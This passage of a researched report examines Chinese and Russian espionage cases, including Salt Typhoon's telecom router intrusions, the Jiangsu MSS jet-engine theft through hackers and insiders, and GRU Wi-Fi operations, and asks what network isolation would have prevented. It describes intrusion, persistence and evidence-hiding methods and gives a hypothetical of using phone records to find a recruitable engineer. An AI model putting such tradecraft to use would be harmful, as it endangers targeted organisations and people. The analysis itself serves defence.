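The Chinese government rejects these attributions. A Chinese official called the F5 attribution "groundless accusations made without evidence". In 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued that the Volt Typhoon traces fitted a criminal ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented the link to the Chinese state to win larger budgets.

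China accuses the NSA of the same things. In 2022 the same centre said that the agency had hacked Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and military research. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, accused the NSA of breaking into the national centre that keeps China's standard time. The ministry said that the NSA first took data from staff members' mobile phones and then used stolen passwords to reach the time centre's computers.

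No court has tested these claims, but they are plausible. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that researchers traced to the NSA. Some of them attacked Cisco and Fortinet firewalls, and both manufacturers confirmed that the flaws were real. American hackers had therefore built tools to attack the same makes of equipment years before the Chinese campaigns. This does not weaken the evidence against the Chinese groups, which for Barracuda, Fortinet and BRICKSTORM comes from investigators who examined the devices.

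### What isolation would have stopped

Investigators have published much more about how these groups got in than about what they took. F5's source code is the clearest technical loss, but no one has said how much of it was taken. The way in matters more for the question of isolation, and it is well documented.

All of these operations needed a live connection from the internet to a device and from the device to the material. An air gap removes both connections, and it blocks this route into a protected network more completely than it blocks any other. The firewall can't be isolated, because its job is to connect networks, but the source code or test data behind it can. Weaker separation also helped the Dutch defence ministry, which had divided its networks from one another. The government credited this with limiting the damage from COATHANGER.

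Isolation does not protect a server, however, if an administrator can manage it from an office computer, because a hacker who captures the administrator's password can manage it too. The BRICKSTORM groups looked for such administrators. Suppliers are another weakness, since the company that services the computers may hold passwords and plans on its own network, behind its own firewall. An intruder who altered a manufacturer's source code might also get malicious code onto the isolated network through a software update.

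If an AI developer disconnected its training cluster, attackers could not use the methods described here to reach the weights stored on it. But its engineers would still discuss the model over office e-mail and connect to the office from home through a VPN gateway, so attackers could still use these methods to read their e-mail.

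## Salt Typhoon: what access to telephone networks gives a spy service

Chinese hackers have also used flaws in edge devices to get into telephone and internet companies. The whole campaign is usually called Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for the best-known group. Telephone companies hold records of who called whom, when and for how long, and often of where the phone was. They seldom hold technical secrets such as aircraft drawings or source code, but their customers include the people who work on them.

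### How the known extent grew

The Washington Post reported in August 2024 that hackers had entered at least two large American internet providers. In October the FBI and CISA confirmed that they were investigating, and said the FBI had found the activity and warned the companies. On 13 November the FBI and CISA (2024) called the campaign "broad and significant" and first described what the hackers had taken. Press reports that autumn named AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and T-Mobile. The hackers had reached phone lines used by senior officials and by Donald Trump and JD Vance, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *PRC cyber-espionage campaign penetrates US telecom infrastructure*.

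The White House said in early December 2024 that Salt Typhoon had hacked eight American telecoms companies, and it added a ninth on 27 December, Fortune (2024) reported. In spring 2025 Brett Leatherman of the FBI's cyber division still put the number at "nine, minimum", according to Anvilogic's *FBI Tracks Persistent Chinese Espionage Threats Across Telecom and Government Networks* (2025).

The known extent grew sharply on 27 August 2025, when agencies from 13 countries, including the NSA, CISA and FBI, published the joint advisory *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). They had found the hackers in government, transport, hotel and military networks as well as telephone companies. The same day, the FBI said the campaign had reached at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries, according to the Daily Herald's *FBI warns Chinese hacking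 campaign has expanded, reaching 80 countries*. Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025) reported that the FBI had also notified at least 600 organisations that the group was interested in their systems. An organisation can receive such a notice without having been hacked, though some newspapers treated the 600 as victims. The most certain figure is still the nine telecoms companies.

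The agencies date the activity to at least 2021, and Leatherman dates it to 2019. If Leatherman is right, the hackers had about five years before anyone exposed them. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), they kept their access for 18 to 36 months in some operations. The average for the BRICKSTORM intrusions was 393 days.

Reports of new victims continued in 2026. In January the Financial Times reported that the campaign had reached the e-mail of staff on four committees of the House of Representatives, including those on China and intelligence. Reuters said it could not verify this (*China hacked email systems of US congressional committee staff, FT reports*, 2026). In February Norway's security service confirmed that the group was active there, according to Breached.Company. It is unclear whether the hackers have been fully removed from American networks. AT&T and Verizon said in late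 December 2024 that their networks were secure, but American officials gave mixed signals in 2025 about whether the hackers had been expelled, according to the Daily Herald. Leatherman warned in August 2025 that the hackers had left hidden ways back in and had copied device settings so that they could break in again.

### Inside the routers

The hackers concentrated on backbone routers, the large machines that direct traffic across a provider's network and on to other networks. From one router they could reach others over links that the companies trusted, including private connections between providers. They also broke into devices whose owners didn't interest them if those devices offered a path to a target.

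NSA, CISA and FBI had not seen the hackers use any zero-days. The agencies listed five publicly known flaws for defenders to fix first, the oldest dating from 2018. Three were in Cisco router software, and one each in products from Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. Defense One reported that many telephone companies had never installed the available fixes. The hackers also exploited easily guessed passwords, which no software update would have corrected. Every break-in that investigators could explain was therefore avoidable, but they could not explain all of them. The agencies called the hackers' way in "a critical information gap", and nobody can say what share of the victims prompt updating would have protected.

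The hackers kept their access largely by changing the routers' settings. They added their addresses to the lists of permitted addresses, opened extra ways to log in, created accounts and set up tunnels, which are private channels that carry data inside ordinary traffic. Some routers can run programs in a separate compartment that administrators seldom check, and the hackers worked from there. They deleted logs or switched off logging. They often broke into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone had noticed them.

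Many routers can copy passing traffic, a function that engineers use to trace faults. The hackers used it to collect particular customers' traffic and to capture administrators' logins, which gave them passwords for more routers. They sent the material out through busy parts of the network, where it was hard to spot. The direct links between providers worried the agencies most, because companies often place few limits on what a connected network may send them.

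The hackers entered T-Mobile's network through another provider's connection and posed as a trusted router at the network's edge, according to the company's account, which TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) summarises. T-Mobile says it stopped them before they reached customers' calls, voicemail or texts, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to check. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised system's cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

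American officials had known for years that the telephone networks were weak. In *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, Gallagher (2026) writes that a report commissioned by CISA and finished in June 2022 warned of "major structural vulnerabilities". CISA kept it from the public for four years. One weakness was SS7, an old system that telephone companies use to pass calls and texts to each other. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to break in. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publication in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. Standards that forced companies to update their routers might well have stopped some of the break-ins, but repairing SS7 alone would not have.

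### Records, conversations and wiretap requests

The FBI and CISA said the hackers stole customers' call records, the private communications of a limited number of people who were mostly in government or politics, and information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests.

The call records are by far the largest category, and published figures vary widely. Nusca (2025), in *‘Salt Typhoon’ Chinese hacking campaign spreads to hundreds of firms*, gives more than a million intercepted records, which also exposed people's locations. Digital Watch's *FBI says China’s Salt Typhoon breached millions of Americans’ data* refers to data from millions of people, and TechCrunch's *Salt Typhoon is hacking the world's phone and internet giants* refers to tens of millions of records about senior officials. One person can generate thousands of records a year, so the number of records is a poor guide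 to how many people the hackers could study. If each record takes up a few hundred bytes, copying a million of them at 100 megabits a second would take less than a minute, compared with about 22 hours for a terabyte of model weights.

Far fewer people had their conversations exposed. The hackers targeted the calls and texts of more than 100 Americans, according to Nusca, but the public statements do not show how many calls the hackers heard.

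The third category came from lawful intercept systems. A 1994 American law requires telephone companies to build their networks so that the authorities can tap a line when a court allows it. The systems that handle these requests therefore show which numbers the authorities are watching. Leatherman told The Washington Post that the hackers had used call records and some law enforcement orders to map who was calling whom and whom the United States suspected of spying. Knowing who is suspected may be worth more to a foreign service than any politician's conversation, because the service can break off contact with an agent whose number is being watched. Not finding an agent's number is some reassurance, though the FBI has other ways to watch people.

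### One engineer's telephone

Phone records can show a spy service who someone works with, even if it can't listen to the calls. Suppose a service has three months of records for an engineer at a laboratory whose computers have no outside connection. On working days she exchanges short calls with the same five numbers, and four of those phones are at the laboratory's address during the day. The phone company's customer records identify who holds the numbers, so the service now has a list of her close colleagues. One of them calls all the others early on Monday mornings and is probably in charge.

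In the second month a debt-collection agency starts ringing her twice a week. She calls two lenders, then a bankruptcy lawyer. Late one night she spends 40 minutes on the phone with a crisis helpline. The service now has a possible reason she might accept money, and a good idea of when to offer it. The wiretap data might also show whether the authorities were already watching her, which her call records would not.

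Any of these inferences could be wrong. She may have called the lawyer on her brother's behalf, and the debt may belong to the number's previous owner. A case officer would want to check before approaching her, but the records have already narrowed a staff of hundreds to a few people worth checking.

### The companies and China's denial

The advisory links the activity to three Chinese companies: Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. They sell cyber products and services to the MSS and the Chinese military, according to the NSA. The US Treasury had sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe in January 2025 for direct involvement in the telephone hacks. That April the FBI was still asking the public for information about the people responsible, and cited a State Department reward of up to $10 million.

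Leatherman said the companies could choose their own targets, and blamed this for the excessive number of victims. In Su Bin's case the hackers had worked from a list of people and technologies. A contractor paid for access has a reason to collect widely and find a customer later, which may explain why the victims included hotels as well as telephone companies. Such wide collection also makes it harder to infer from the victims what the Chinese government wanted.

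China denies involvement, and Nusca notes that its officials have accused American companies of fabricating evidence to frame the country. The dispute revived in August 2026 over *Stranger Pings* (2026), a report by the House Select Committee on China about three Chinese state-owned carriers that had lost or failed to obtain American licences between 2019 and 2022. The carriers had kept equipment and network links in the United States because the regulators' orders did not require them to remove either. Investigators examined routing data from the days when the campaign became public. Such data records the paths that internet traffic can take, and China Mobile International's network appeared at least 192 times in routes to the hackers' servers, according to The Next Web's *Chinese carriers were pushed out of US networks* (2026).

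The committee acknowledged that this was not definitive and did not allege that the carrier's American staff knew of the hacking. Its caution was justified, since traffic to any server crosses whichever networks connect to it. Chinese experts quoted by Chen (2026), in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*, objected that the claims ignored how global communications work. That objection weakens the routing evidence somewhat but does not rebut the advisory, which agencies from 13 countries based on investigations of the hacked networks.

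### From the records to the person

NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the stolen data could let Chinese intelligence "identify and track their targets' communications and movements around the world". Telephone records alone would allow much of this, and hotel and transport records would also show where people travel and stay. The theft of the records is documented, and the FBI found that the hackers mapped people's contacts.

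It is an inference that a case officer would then use the records to choose and approach someone inside a laboratory, since the advisory describes a capability and does not report that anyone was approached. The known targets of eavesdropping were mainly politicians and officials, which suggests that political intelligence and the protection of China's own agents were the priorities. *Communications Networks Safety and Security*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls communications espionage the centrepiece of Chinese collection and treats the use of clandestine agents as a separate activity.

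There are still good reasons to take the inference seriously. The three companies' customers include the MSS, and court records from another case show that one of its provincial bureaus recruited engineers while hackers targeted the same technology. A recruiter has to find out who has access, who is under strain and who is being watched, and the stolen data bears on all three. A service that held such records would probably consult them before at least some approaches. It is not known how often this happens or how much it improves the chance of success.

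The telephone companies could not isolate their whole networks, but they could have kept their router controls off the public internet. This would have closed one important way in, because the listed Cisco flaws were in features for managing routers remotely.

An air gap at the laboratory would not have protected its employees' call records, because the laboratory never held them. Banning phones from the building would hide little, since a phone left in a car outside every weekday still shows where its owner works. Encrypted calling apps hide more, because they conceal the conversation and keep the call out of the telephone company's ordinary records, although the company can still see roughly where the phone is. But an engineer cannot make everyone who calls, such as a debt collector, use one, and ordinary calls still appear in the records.

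## The Jiangsu bureau and the jet engine: hackers and recruited engineers together

The MSS bureau in Jiangsu, the province north-west of Shanghai, approached engineers and also directed hackers against companies that made the kind of technology those engineers worked on.

The bureau wanted engine technology that could serve the C919, a single-aisle airliner that the Chinese state company COMAC was developing to compete with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. COMAC had chosen a Western engine, the LEAP, made by CFM International. GE Aerospace's *Great LEAP Forward* (2024) says that GE and the French company Safran own CFM equally. The LEAP is a turbofan, which gets most of its thrust from a large fan at the front, and burns 15 to 20 per cent less fuel than its predecessor. Meanwhile, a Chinese state company was trying to develop a comparable engine.

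Much of the public evidence comes from two American prosecutions. In October 2018 prosecutors charged two of the bureau's officers, six hackers and two company employees, none of whom has stood trial. In the other case, a jury convicted an MSS officer named Xu Yanjun. In October 2019 the American security company CrowdStrike described these and other cases as a single campaign, which it called Turbine Panda. CrowdStrike is the only source for some of the connections it drew.

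### Break-ins at the suppliers

The hackers broke into the computers of Capstone Turbine, a gas turbine manufacturer in Los Angeles, on 8 January 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (2018). They created an account on its mail server and used the account to test a phishing message. In 2012 they put malware on Capstone's website to infect visitors' computers. This method, called a watering hole attack, suits industrial espionage because a supplier's website attracts people from the same industry.

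Prosecutors listed 13 victims, including companies in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon that made parts for the turbofan. The hackers got into the Arizona company by phishing in May 2012. That December one of them, Liu Chunliang, gave another hacker his login and advice on how to package the data without attracting much notice. In February 2013 someone used the login and the advice to compress confidential company files.

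Liu also learned from other hackers. In August 2013 he sent a colleague a news article on how the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, had broken into an Australian company that registers internet addresses. In December the Jiangsu hackers used the same method on the same company to hijack the addresses of a technology company in San Diego. Over the next six weeks they accessed about 40 of the San Diego company's computers. One of the hackers had given some of the group's malware to a friend, who allegedly attacked the San Diego company for private gain.

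Prosecutors alleged thefts from the Arizona, San Diego and Oregon companies but did not say how much the hackers took or which designs. They also did not explain what first exposed the campaign, though the Oregon company found and removed the malware on its computers in May 2015. As at Boeing, an air gap around the design files would have stopped these thefts. But the suppliers' websites and mail servers had to stay online, and the hackers could still have used them to attack other companies.

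### The laptop in Suzhou

CFM's French partner had an office in Suzhou, a city in Jiangsu. The indictment does not name the company, but Roll Call's *Report underground hackers and spies helped China steal jet secrets* (2019), which summarises CrowdStrike's findings, identifies it as Safran. In mid-November 2013 an officer of the Jiangsu bureau met Tian Xi, a product manager at the office, in a restaurant. On 27 November the officer wrote that he would bring "the horse" that night, meaning Trojan horse malware. He asked Tian to take the French staff out to dinner so that he could pretend to run into them. In December he asked Tian three times whether he had planted the malware.

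On 17 January 2014 the officer met Gu Gen, who managed the office's computers and their security, at the same restaurant. Gu mentioned that Safran was warning staff about a fake e-mail from senior management. The officer did not know whether the bureau's own hackers had written it, so he asked Chai Meng, the section chief who coordinated them. Chai said the hackers had sent a message posing as network management. Two parts of the bureau were evidently targeting the same office without keeping each other fully informed.

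On 25 January, Tian used a USB stick to infect a company laptop with malware called Sakula, then texted, "The horse was planted this morning." The malware contacted an internet address that the hackers had made to look like the Massachusetts supplier's. They had used the same address against the San Diego company, so investigators could connect the two intrusions.

On 19 February a Safran computer contacted another of the hackers' addresses, and American authorities alerted the French. A week later Safran asked Gu, one of the bureau's informants, to help investigate the intrusion by searching the company's records for that address. Gu warned the bureau the same day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, and within hours someone had deleted the address from Liu's account.

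Prosecutors did not describe any particular theft from Safran. But in September 2014, the hackers used one of Safran's web addresses for the watering hole attack that infected the Oregon supplier, and they stole data from that supplier until May 2015. Tian's malware may have helped them gain control of the address, but the indictment does not make that connection.

It is less clear why the bureau used insiders here. CrowdStrike believed the bureau recruited employees on the rare occasions when its hackers could not find a way in, according to *Building China's Comac C919 airplane involved a lot of hacking, report says*. This may be true of Suzhou, but prosecutors did not allege that hacking had failed there. The officer had also arranged to give Tian the malware seven weeks before Gu mentioned the fake e-mail, so the bureau may have been trying both methods at once.

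Tian carried the malware in by hand, so an air gap would not have kept it out. But an air gap would have cut the malware off from the hackers' servers, which it relied on, so the operation as the bureau ran it would have failed after the infection. To get files out, the bureau would have needed Tian to carry them, at greater personal risk.

### A lecture in Nanjing

Xu Yanjun worked in the part of the Jiangsu bureau responsible for science and technology. Between 2013 and 2018 he and his colleagues invited foreign aviation experts to lecture in China, according to the federal appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024). Before each visit Xu met engineers from state-owned aviation companies or the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics to learn what technology they wanted. The engineers also met the visitor, then assessed the information and suggested follow-up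 questions. Xu posed as "Qu Hui", a director of a provincial science association, and mostly chose people with connections to China. His targets included staff at Honeywell, Boeing and Safran.

In March 2017 a man calling himself Chen Feng, who claimed to run the Nanjing university's international office, used LinkedIn to invite David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer in the United States, to give a lecture. Chen suggested that Zheng speak about his specialty, composite fan blades, and offered to pay his travel costs. Zheng accepted because he was already planning to visit family in China. He told Chen that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before leaving, he copied five export-controlled GE training documents to his own computer without permission.

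Chen introduced Zheng to "Qu Hui" in China and, after the lecture, gave him $3,500 for the talk and his travel. Zheng understood that the money came from Xu, who invited him to come back whenever he liked.

The FBI began investigating the trip and interviewed Zheng in November 2017. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. At the FBI's direction, he told Chen and Xu that he was interested in another exchange. Xu sent a list of "domestic requirements" and asked for a listing of every file on Zheng's computer, with instructions for making one. Xu was asking an employee for the kind of listing that Su Bin's partners had taken from Boeing's network by hacking.

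When the listing arrived, Xu asked Zheng to download the GE files and bring them to a meeting. Zheng said GE was sending him to Europe that spring, so he could not travel to China. Xu agreed to meet him in Europe. He told Zheng to bring his work laptop and to copy the files to a portable drive beforehand. Prosecutors said the drive was a precaution in case Xu could not get into the laptop. When Zheng insisted on Belgium, Xu suggested a coffee shop, where other GE staff would be less likely to see them.

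Belgian police arrested Xu and an MSS colleague in April 2018. Xu was carrying $7,000 in envelopes, several blank memory cards and an empty hard drive. The police also found photographs of Zheng's family and a handwritten page of questions about GE's fan blades. Someone remotely wiped one of the two men's four phones soon after the arrest, but the others contained documents and messages about Xu's work.

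Xu was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. The jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets and commit economic espionage. The judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, according to the department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. The appeal court upheld the result in July 2024 and again in an amended opinion that August, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2024). The United States released Xu that November in a prisoner exchange with China.

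The verdict proved less about Safran than about GE, because it does not show whether all the jurors accepted the account of the hacking. Xu argued on appeal that prosecutors wrongly combined the hacking of Safran with the approach to Zheng, so that different jurors might have convicted him for different things. Davis replied that the jurors had to agree on the conspiracy but not on any one act within it.

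As far as is publicly known, Xu gained little. He once told Zheng that files Zheng had provided earlier contained "pretty good stuff", but Zheng was cooperating with the FBI by then, and it is unclear which files Xu meant. What first drew the FBI's attention to the trip is also not public.

An air gap could have kept the most valuable designs off a laptop an engineer travelled with, if GE had also stopped engineers from copying them to portable drives. It would not have prevented the lecture or a conversation about the handwritten questions.

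### Ji Chaoqun, who looked for recruits

Ji Chaoqun went to Chicago as an engineering student and later joined the US Army Reserve. Prosecutors charged him in September 2018 with working for the Jiangsu bureau without notifying the US government. He had given the bureau biographical information on engineers and scientists it might recruit. A jury convicted him in September 2022 of acting as an agent of China and of lying to the Army, and a judge sentenced him to eight years in prison. He was released in the same exchange as Xu.

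The verdict established Ji's link to Chinese intelligence. CrowdStrike said Ji would have passed candidates to Xu, according to news technologie 713 (2019), a blog that reposted a press article on CrowdStrike's findings. An air gap would have made no difference to Ji's work, because finding out where an engineer worked did not require access to the employer's network.

### Zheng Xiaoqing, who hid files in a sunrise

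Zheng Xiaoqing worked for another part of GE, designing seals that limit leaks inside steam turbines. He also ran two companies in China that were developing turbine seals. He had told GE about a family business there that might supply aircraft engine parts, and GE had warned him not to use its proprietary information. The FBI's Cincinnati office learned in November 2017, the month it interviewed David Zheng, that Zheng Xiaoqing had lectured at the same Nanjing university that summer. The FBI told GE, which found more than 400 encrypted files on his work computer and installed software to record his screen.

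On 5 July 2018 the software recorded Zheng encrypting 40 files about turbine seals and hiding them inside a picture of a sunrise, according to the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Zheng* (Nardini, 2024). He e-mailed the picture to his private account under the subject line "nice view" and flew to China the next day. The FBI arrested him on 1 August, after his return. The encryption had already made GE suspicious. Its head of cyber security had never seen another employee encrypt files on a company computer.

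Zheng Xiaoqing faced 12 charges. The jury convicted him only of conspiring to commit economic espionage, acquitted him on four counts and could not agree on the other seven. He was sentenced to two years in prison.

Prosecutors proved only a limited connection between him and the Chinese state. They showed that his companies sought money from local governments and that he planned joint work with state universities. The appeal court held that the jury could infer that he intended to benefit China, and that the law did not require proof that China had directed him. "A volunteer spy is just as guilty as one recruited," Nardini wrote. The court record shows no role for the MSS, and it describes the FBI investigation that uncovered the lecture as unrelated. His case should not be counted as a Jiangsu bureau operation, even though he lectured at the university whose engineers helped Xu.

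GE's seal designs left the company as an e-mail attachment. Keeping them on an isolated network would have blocked that, but the engineer who took them was allowed to use the files for his work, so he could still have tried to carry copies home.

### What the combination added

Court records support the claim that one office ran both the hackers and the recruiters. Davis names two officers, Zha Rong and Chai Meng, who helped Xu recruit visiting experts. The 2018 indictment alleges that the same two men supervised the hackers and the Suzhou insiders.

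Gu, whom Safran had asked to help with an investigation, warned the hackers about it, which the malware could not easily have done. The BRICKSTORM groups later monitored their victims' investigators through the network, but they needed access that the victim had not yet found and removed. Gu's warning helped the bureau only to a limited extent. American and French authorities already knew about the address when the hackers deleted it, and the hackers continued elsewhere for more than a year.

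The hackers also made the insiders' work easier and safer. Once the malware was running, Tian did not need to choose documents or keep smuggling them out, because the hackers could in principle select and copy them remotely. Tian's part was over in a morning, which lowered the chance that a colleague would notice. The arrangement also let the bureau use someone who knew little about engines.

Suzhou was an especially good place to try this. The officer could meet Safran's employees in a nearby restaurant, in his own province, where the MSS was also responsible for catching foreign spies. Reaching an engineer in the United States was harder, which helps explain the invitations to lecture in China. Xu lost that protection when he went to Belgium, and prosecutors got much of their evidence from the phones seized after his arrest. The hackers avoided this risk by staying at home. According to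 Roll Call, CrowdStrike also reported that the MSS had warned its hackers not to attend conferences abroad for fear of arrest.

The lectures gave Chinese engineers a chance to ask about what they did not understand. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington technology-policy institute ITIF, lists "technology transfer disguised as collaboration" alongside hacking and insider theft as part of Chinese economic espionage. Such collaboration is well suited to obtaining knowledge that engineers have never written down, although an expert who sticks to published material may reveal very little.

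CrowdStrike went further and linked the whole effort to the needs of state-owned aircraft companies. These companies probably helped identify gaps in China's technology, which the intelligence services were then told to fill, according to Computer Weekly's *Researchers reveal the cyber campaign that built China's new airliner*. CrowdStrike relied partly on timing, since the break-in at Capstone began about a month after COMAC chose its engine supplier. The timing could be a coincidence, and CrowdStrike acknowledged that outsiders can see little of how such requests reach the spies (Paganini, 2019, *China-linked cyberspies Turbine PANDA targeted aerospace firms for years*). Xu's meetings with engineers before each lecture are better evidence that industry guided the spying, though they concern the recruiters rather than the hackers.

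CrowdStrike also linked the Jiangsu bureau to the thefts of personal data from the health insurer Anthem and the US government's personnel office, according to Computerworld's *China supported C919 airliner development through cyberespionage*. Such data could help the bureau find recruits, but the court records of the engine cases do not show that it used the data this way.

### How much it helped the Chinese engine

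The CJ-1000A is the planned Chinese engine for the C919. COMAC displayed a half-size model in June 2011 and said it had already tested prototype components, according to Andrew Erickson (2011). The earliest dated break-in at a supplier of parts for the Western turbofan came in May 2012. Data from those suppliers cannot have started the Chinese programme, though it could have influenced the detailed design or helped engineers avoid mistakes.

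CrowdStrike believed that espionage had saved the engine's makers years of development, according to news technologie 713. It admitted that it was hard to say whether the engine was a direct copy, My TechDecisions reported. Prosecutors alleged that the stolen data could spare Chinese companies research costs, but did not identify a Chinese part made using it. CrowdStrike noted that Chinese staff could also learn from the C919's foreign suppliers legally, because those suppliers had to assemble components in China through joint ventures with COMAC.

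In two of the cases, the courts estimated GE's possible losses, but not China's gains. The judge in Xu's case reached a figure of about $50 million by assuming that a Chinese rival would take 1 per cent of GE's commercial engine business for one year. GE put the cost of developing an engine at $107 million. In Zheng Xiaoqing's case, the judge estimated GE's potential lost profits at just over $1 million.

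In early 2024 the C919 made its international debut in Singapore, still with CFM engines. AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, describes the fan of China's CJ-1000A as conservative and expects Western engines to cope better with heat and last longer. The aviation data company OAG forecast in January 2026 that the first deliveries of the Chinese engine were likely in 2027 or 2028, with mass production from 2030, according to Residual Research. If that is right, the engine will reach customers about 17 years after the break-in at Capstone. As with the stolen fighter data, the files did not enable China to manufacture an equal product quickly. They could still have helped substantially, because nobody knows how long the work would have taken without them.

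## Russian Wi-Fi operations near the target, 2016 to 2022

In April 2018, the MIVD stopped four Russian officers who had come to The Hague to get within range of a Wi-Fi network. They worked for Unit 26165, a GRU hacking unit that security companies call APT28 or Fancy Bear. That same month, Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, who had travelled to meet an engineer.

Most of the detail comes from equipment the four left behind and from a US indictment of seven GRU officers, which has not gone to trial. The indictment, *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets*, was filed in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania in October 2018.

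### Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne

The unit did much of its hacking from Russia. Among the victims in the indictment, Westinghouse, an American company that designs nuclear reactors, had the secrets most like Boeing's or GE's. In December 2014 the hackers registered a web address that differed from Westinghouse's only in having a "q" in place of the "g". They sent phishing messages to the work accounts of at least five employees and later to four personal accounts, and obtained several passwords. The indictment mentions no trip to Westinghouse.

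The unit sent officers to Rio de Janeiro to target Wi-Fi networks used by anti-doping officials, whose investigations had led to bans on Russian athletes at the 2016 Olympics there. Aleksei Morenets spent nine days in the city in July and returned for six days in August with Evgenii Serebriakov. A third officer, Ivan Yermakov, supported them remotely. Within minutes of looking up a hotel chain that was hosting Olympic officials, he was researching the routers in its hotels and how to break into them.

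It is hard to tell how much the Rio trips contributed. About 15 hours before the two men flew home, an Olympic official in Brazil logged in to the database of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which held athletes' medical records. The hackers captured the official's password and used it to get in. The indictment describes this as part of the on-site operation but does not explain how they got the password. The security company Trellix, in *The Evolution of Russian Physical-Cyber Espionage*, attributes the access to phishing.

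The hackers also tried 24,227 times in August to break into a database through a website of the US Anti-Doping Agency. On 6 September they obtained the password of one of the agency's officials, who had been working over hotel Wi-Fi in Rio. The password gave them access to a mailbox of more than 90,000 messages, including summaries of athletes' test results and medicines. The US Department of Justice, in *U.S. Attorney Brady Announces Charges Against 7 Russian Military Hackers*, attributes this theft to the on-site operation. But Morenets and Serebriakov had left 18 days earlier, so either the unit still had access to a network in Rio or it got the password another way.

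The evidence is stronger for Lausanne, where the same two men broke into a Canadian official's laptop that September. The next day, the official found someone else's message in the "sent" folder, ending with the garbled phone signature "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen". Even so, the hackers stayed in the Canadian organisation's network for about five weeks, until the organisation took it offline. The unit published much of what it stole from the sporting bodies, including records of nearly 250 athletes, under the name of an invented activist group.

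The dates for Rio do not quite fit the indictment's explanation that teams travelled when remote hacking had fallen short. Morenets first arrived on 10 July, eight days before the first listed scans of WADA's network and 25 days before the first phishing messages. Prosecutors may have left out earlier attempts. But he may also have gone early because the Olympics brought the officials together for only a few weeks, and waiting for phishing to fail risked missing them.

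### The car in The Hague

Morenets and Serebriakov landed in Amsterdam on 10 April 2018 with two other officers, Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin, who were there to support them. All four had diplomatic passports, and an official from the Russian embassy escorted them through customs. They checked in to a hotel next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The next day Sotnikov and Minin hired a car and hid the equipment in its boot.

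The OPCW was then investigating chemical weapons in Syria and the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer. According to *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), the MIVD's director said the Russians' equipment held no information about why they had targeted the OPCW. But their onward plans make the motive fairly clear. They had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April, and Serebriakov had searched online for the Spiez laboratory, which had analysed the poison used on Skripal.

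On 13 April they parked with the boot facing the headquarters and aimed an antenna at it, covered by a jacket. The equipment could intercept Wi-Fi signals at long range and collect users' passwords. The team could operate it from a laptop, or from further away over 4G. Serebriakov's backpack also contained a Wi-Fi Pineapple, a device costing about $100 that imitates a legitimate wireless network so that people connect to it by mistake.

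Dutch officers had been following the men since their arrival, according to Trellix, and intervened after the men switched on the equipment. Morenets tried to destroy a phone. The MIVD put all four on a plane to Moscow that day. It has not explained how it knew to follow them, though the Dutch newspaper NRC later reported that a GRU man at the embassy had been calling Moscow constantly, which may have exposed the operation.

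The GRU also tried to enter the OPCW's networks from Russia that April, according to the UK government's *Minister for Europe statement*. A failed remote attempt likely prompted the GRU to send the team, but this is unproven because the statement does not say whether the attempt came before the trip. GRU hackers went back to e-mail in May, within weeks of losing the team, and sent OPCW employees phishing messages that appeared to come from the Swiss authorities. Britain's cyber security centre thought the recipients were probably due to attend a conference in Spiez, according to the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*.

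### What the capture cost

The four men had travelled under their real names. Morenets was carrying a receipt for a taxi from a street behind the unit's headquarters to the airport. Reporters found that he had once registered a Lada at the unit's address, according to Bellingcat's *305 Car Registrations May Point to Massive GRU Security Breach* (2018). They searched for other cars registered there and got a list of 305 people with their passport numbers and, in most cases, mobile numbers. Bellingcat did not establish that all of them were GRU officers, but any who were would have found it harder to travel under their own names.

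The equipment exposed earlier operations besides the one in Lausanne. It had connected to a hotel's Wi-Fi network in Kuala Lumpur, and British officials linked the Malaysian trip to an attempt to spy on the investigation into Flight MH17, the airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014. A photograph showed Serebriakov at the Rio Olympics. The GRU also lost the chance to carry out its planned operation in Switzerland.

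Some of the damage to the GRU depended on the Dutch government's decision to go public. It kept the affair secret for almost six months, then published the men's names and photographs in October 2018. The defence minister told parliament that this would hamper further operations abroad (Dutch Ministry of Defence, *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague*, 2018). The American charges followed the same day. In July 2020 the EU included all four men in its first cyber sanctions, RFE/RL reported. The sanctions included travel bans and asset freezes, according to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2020).

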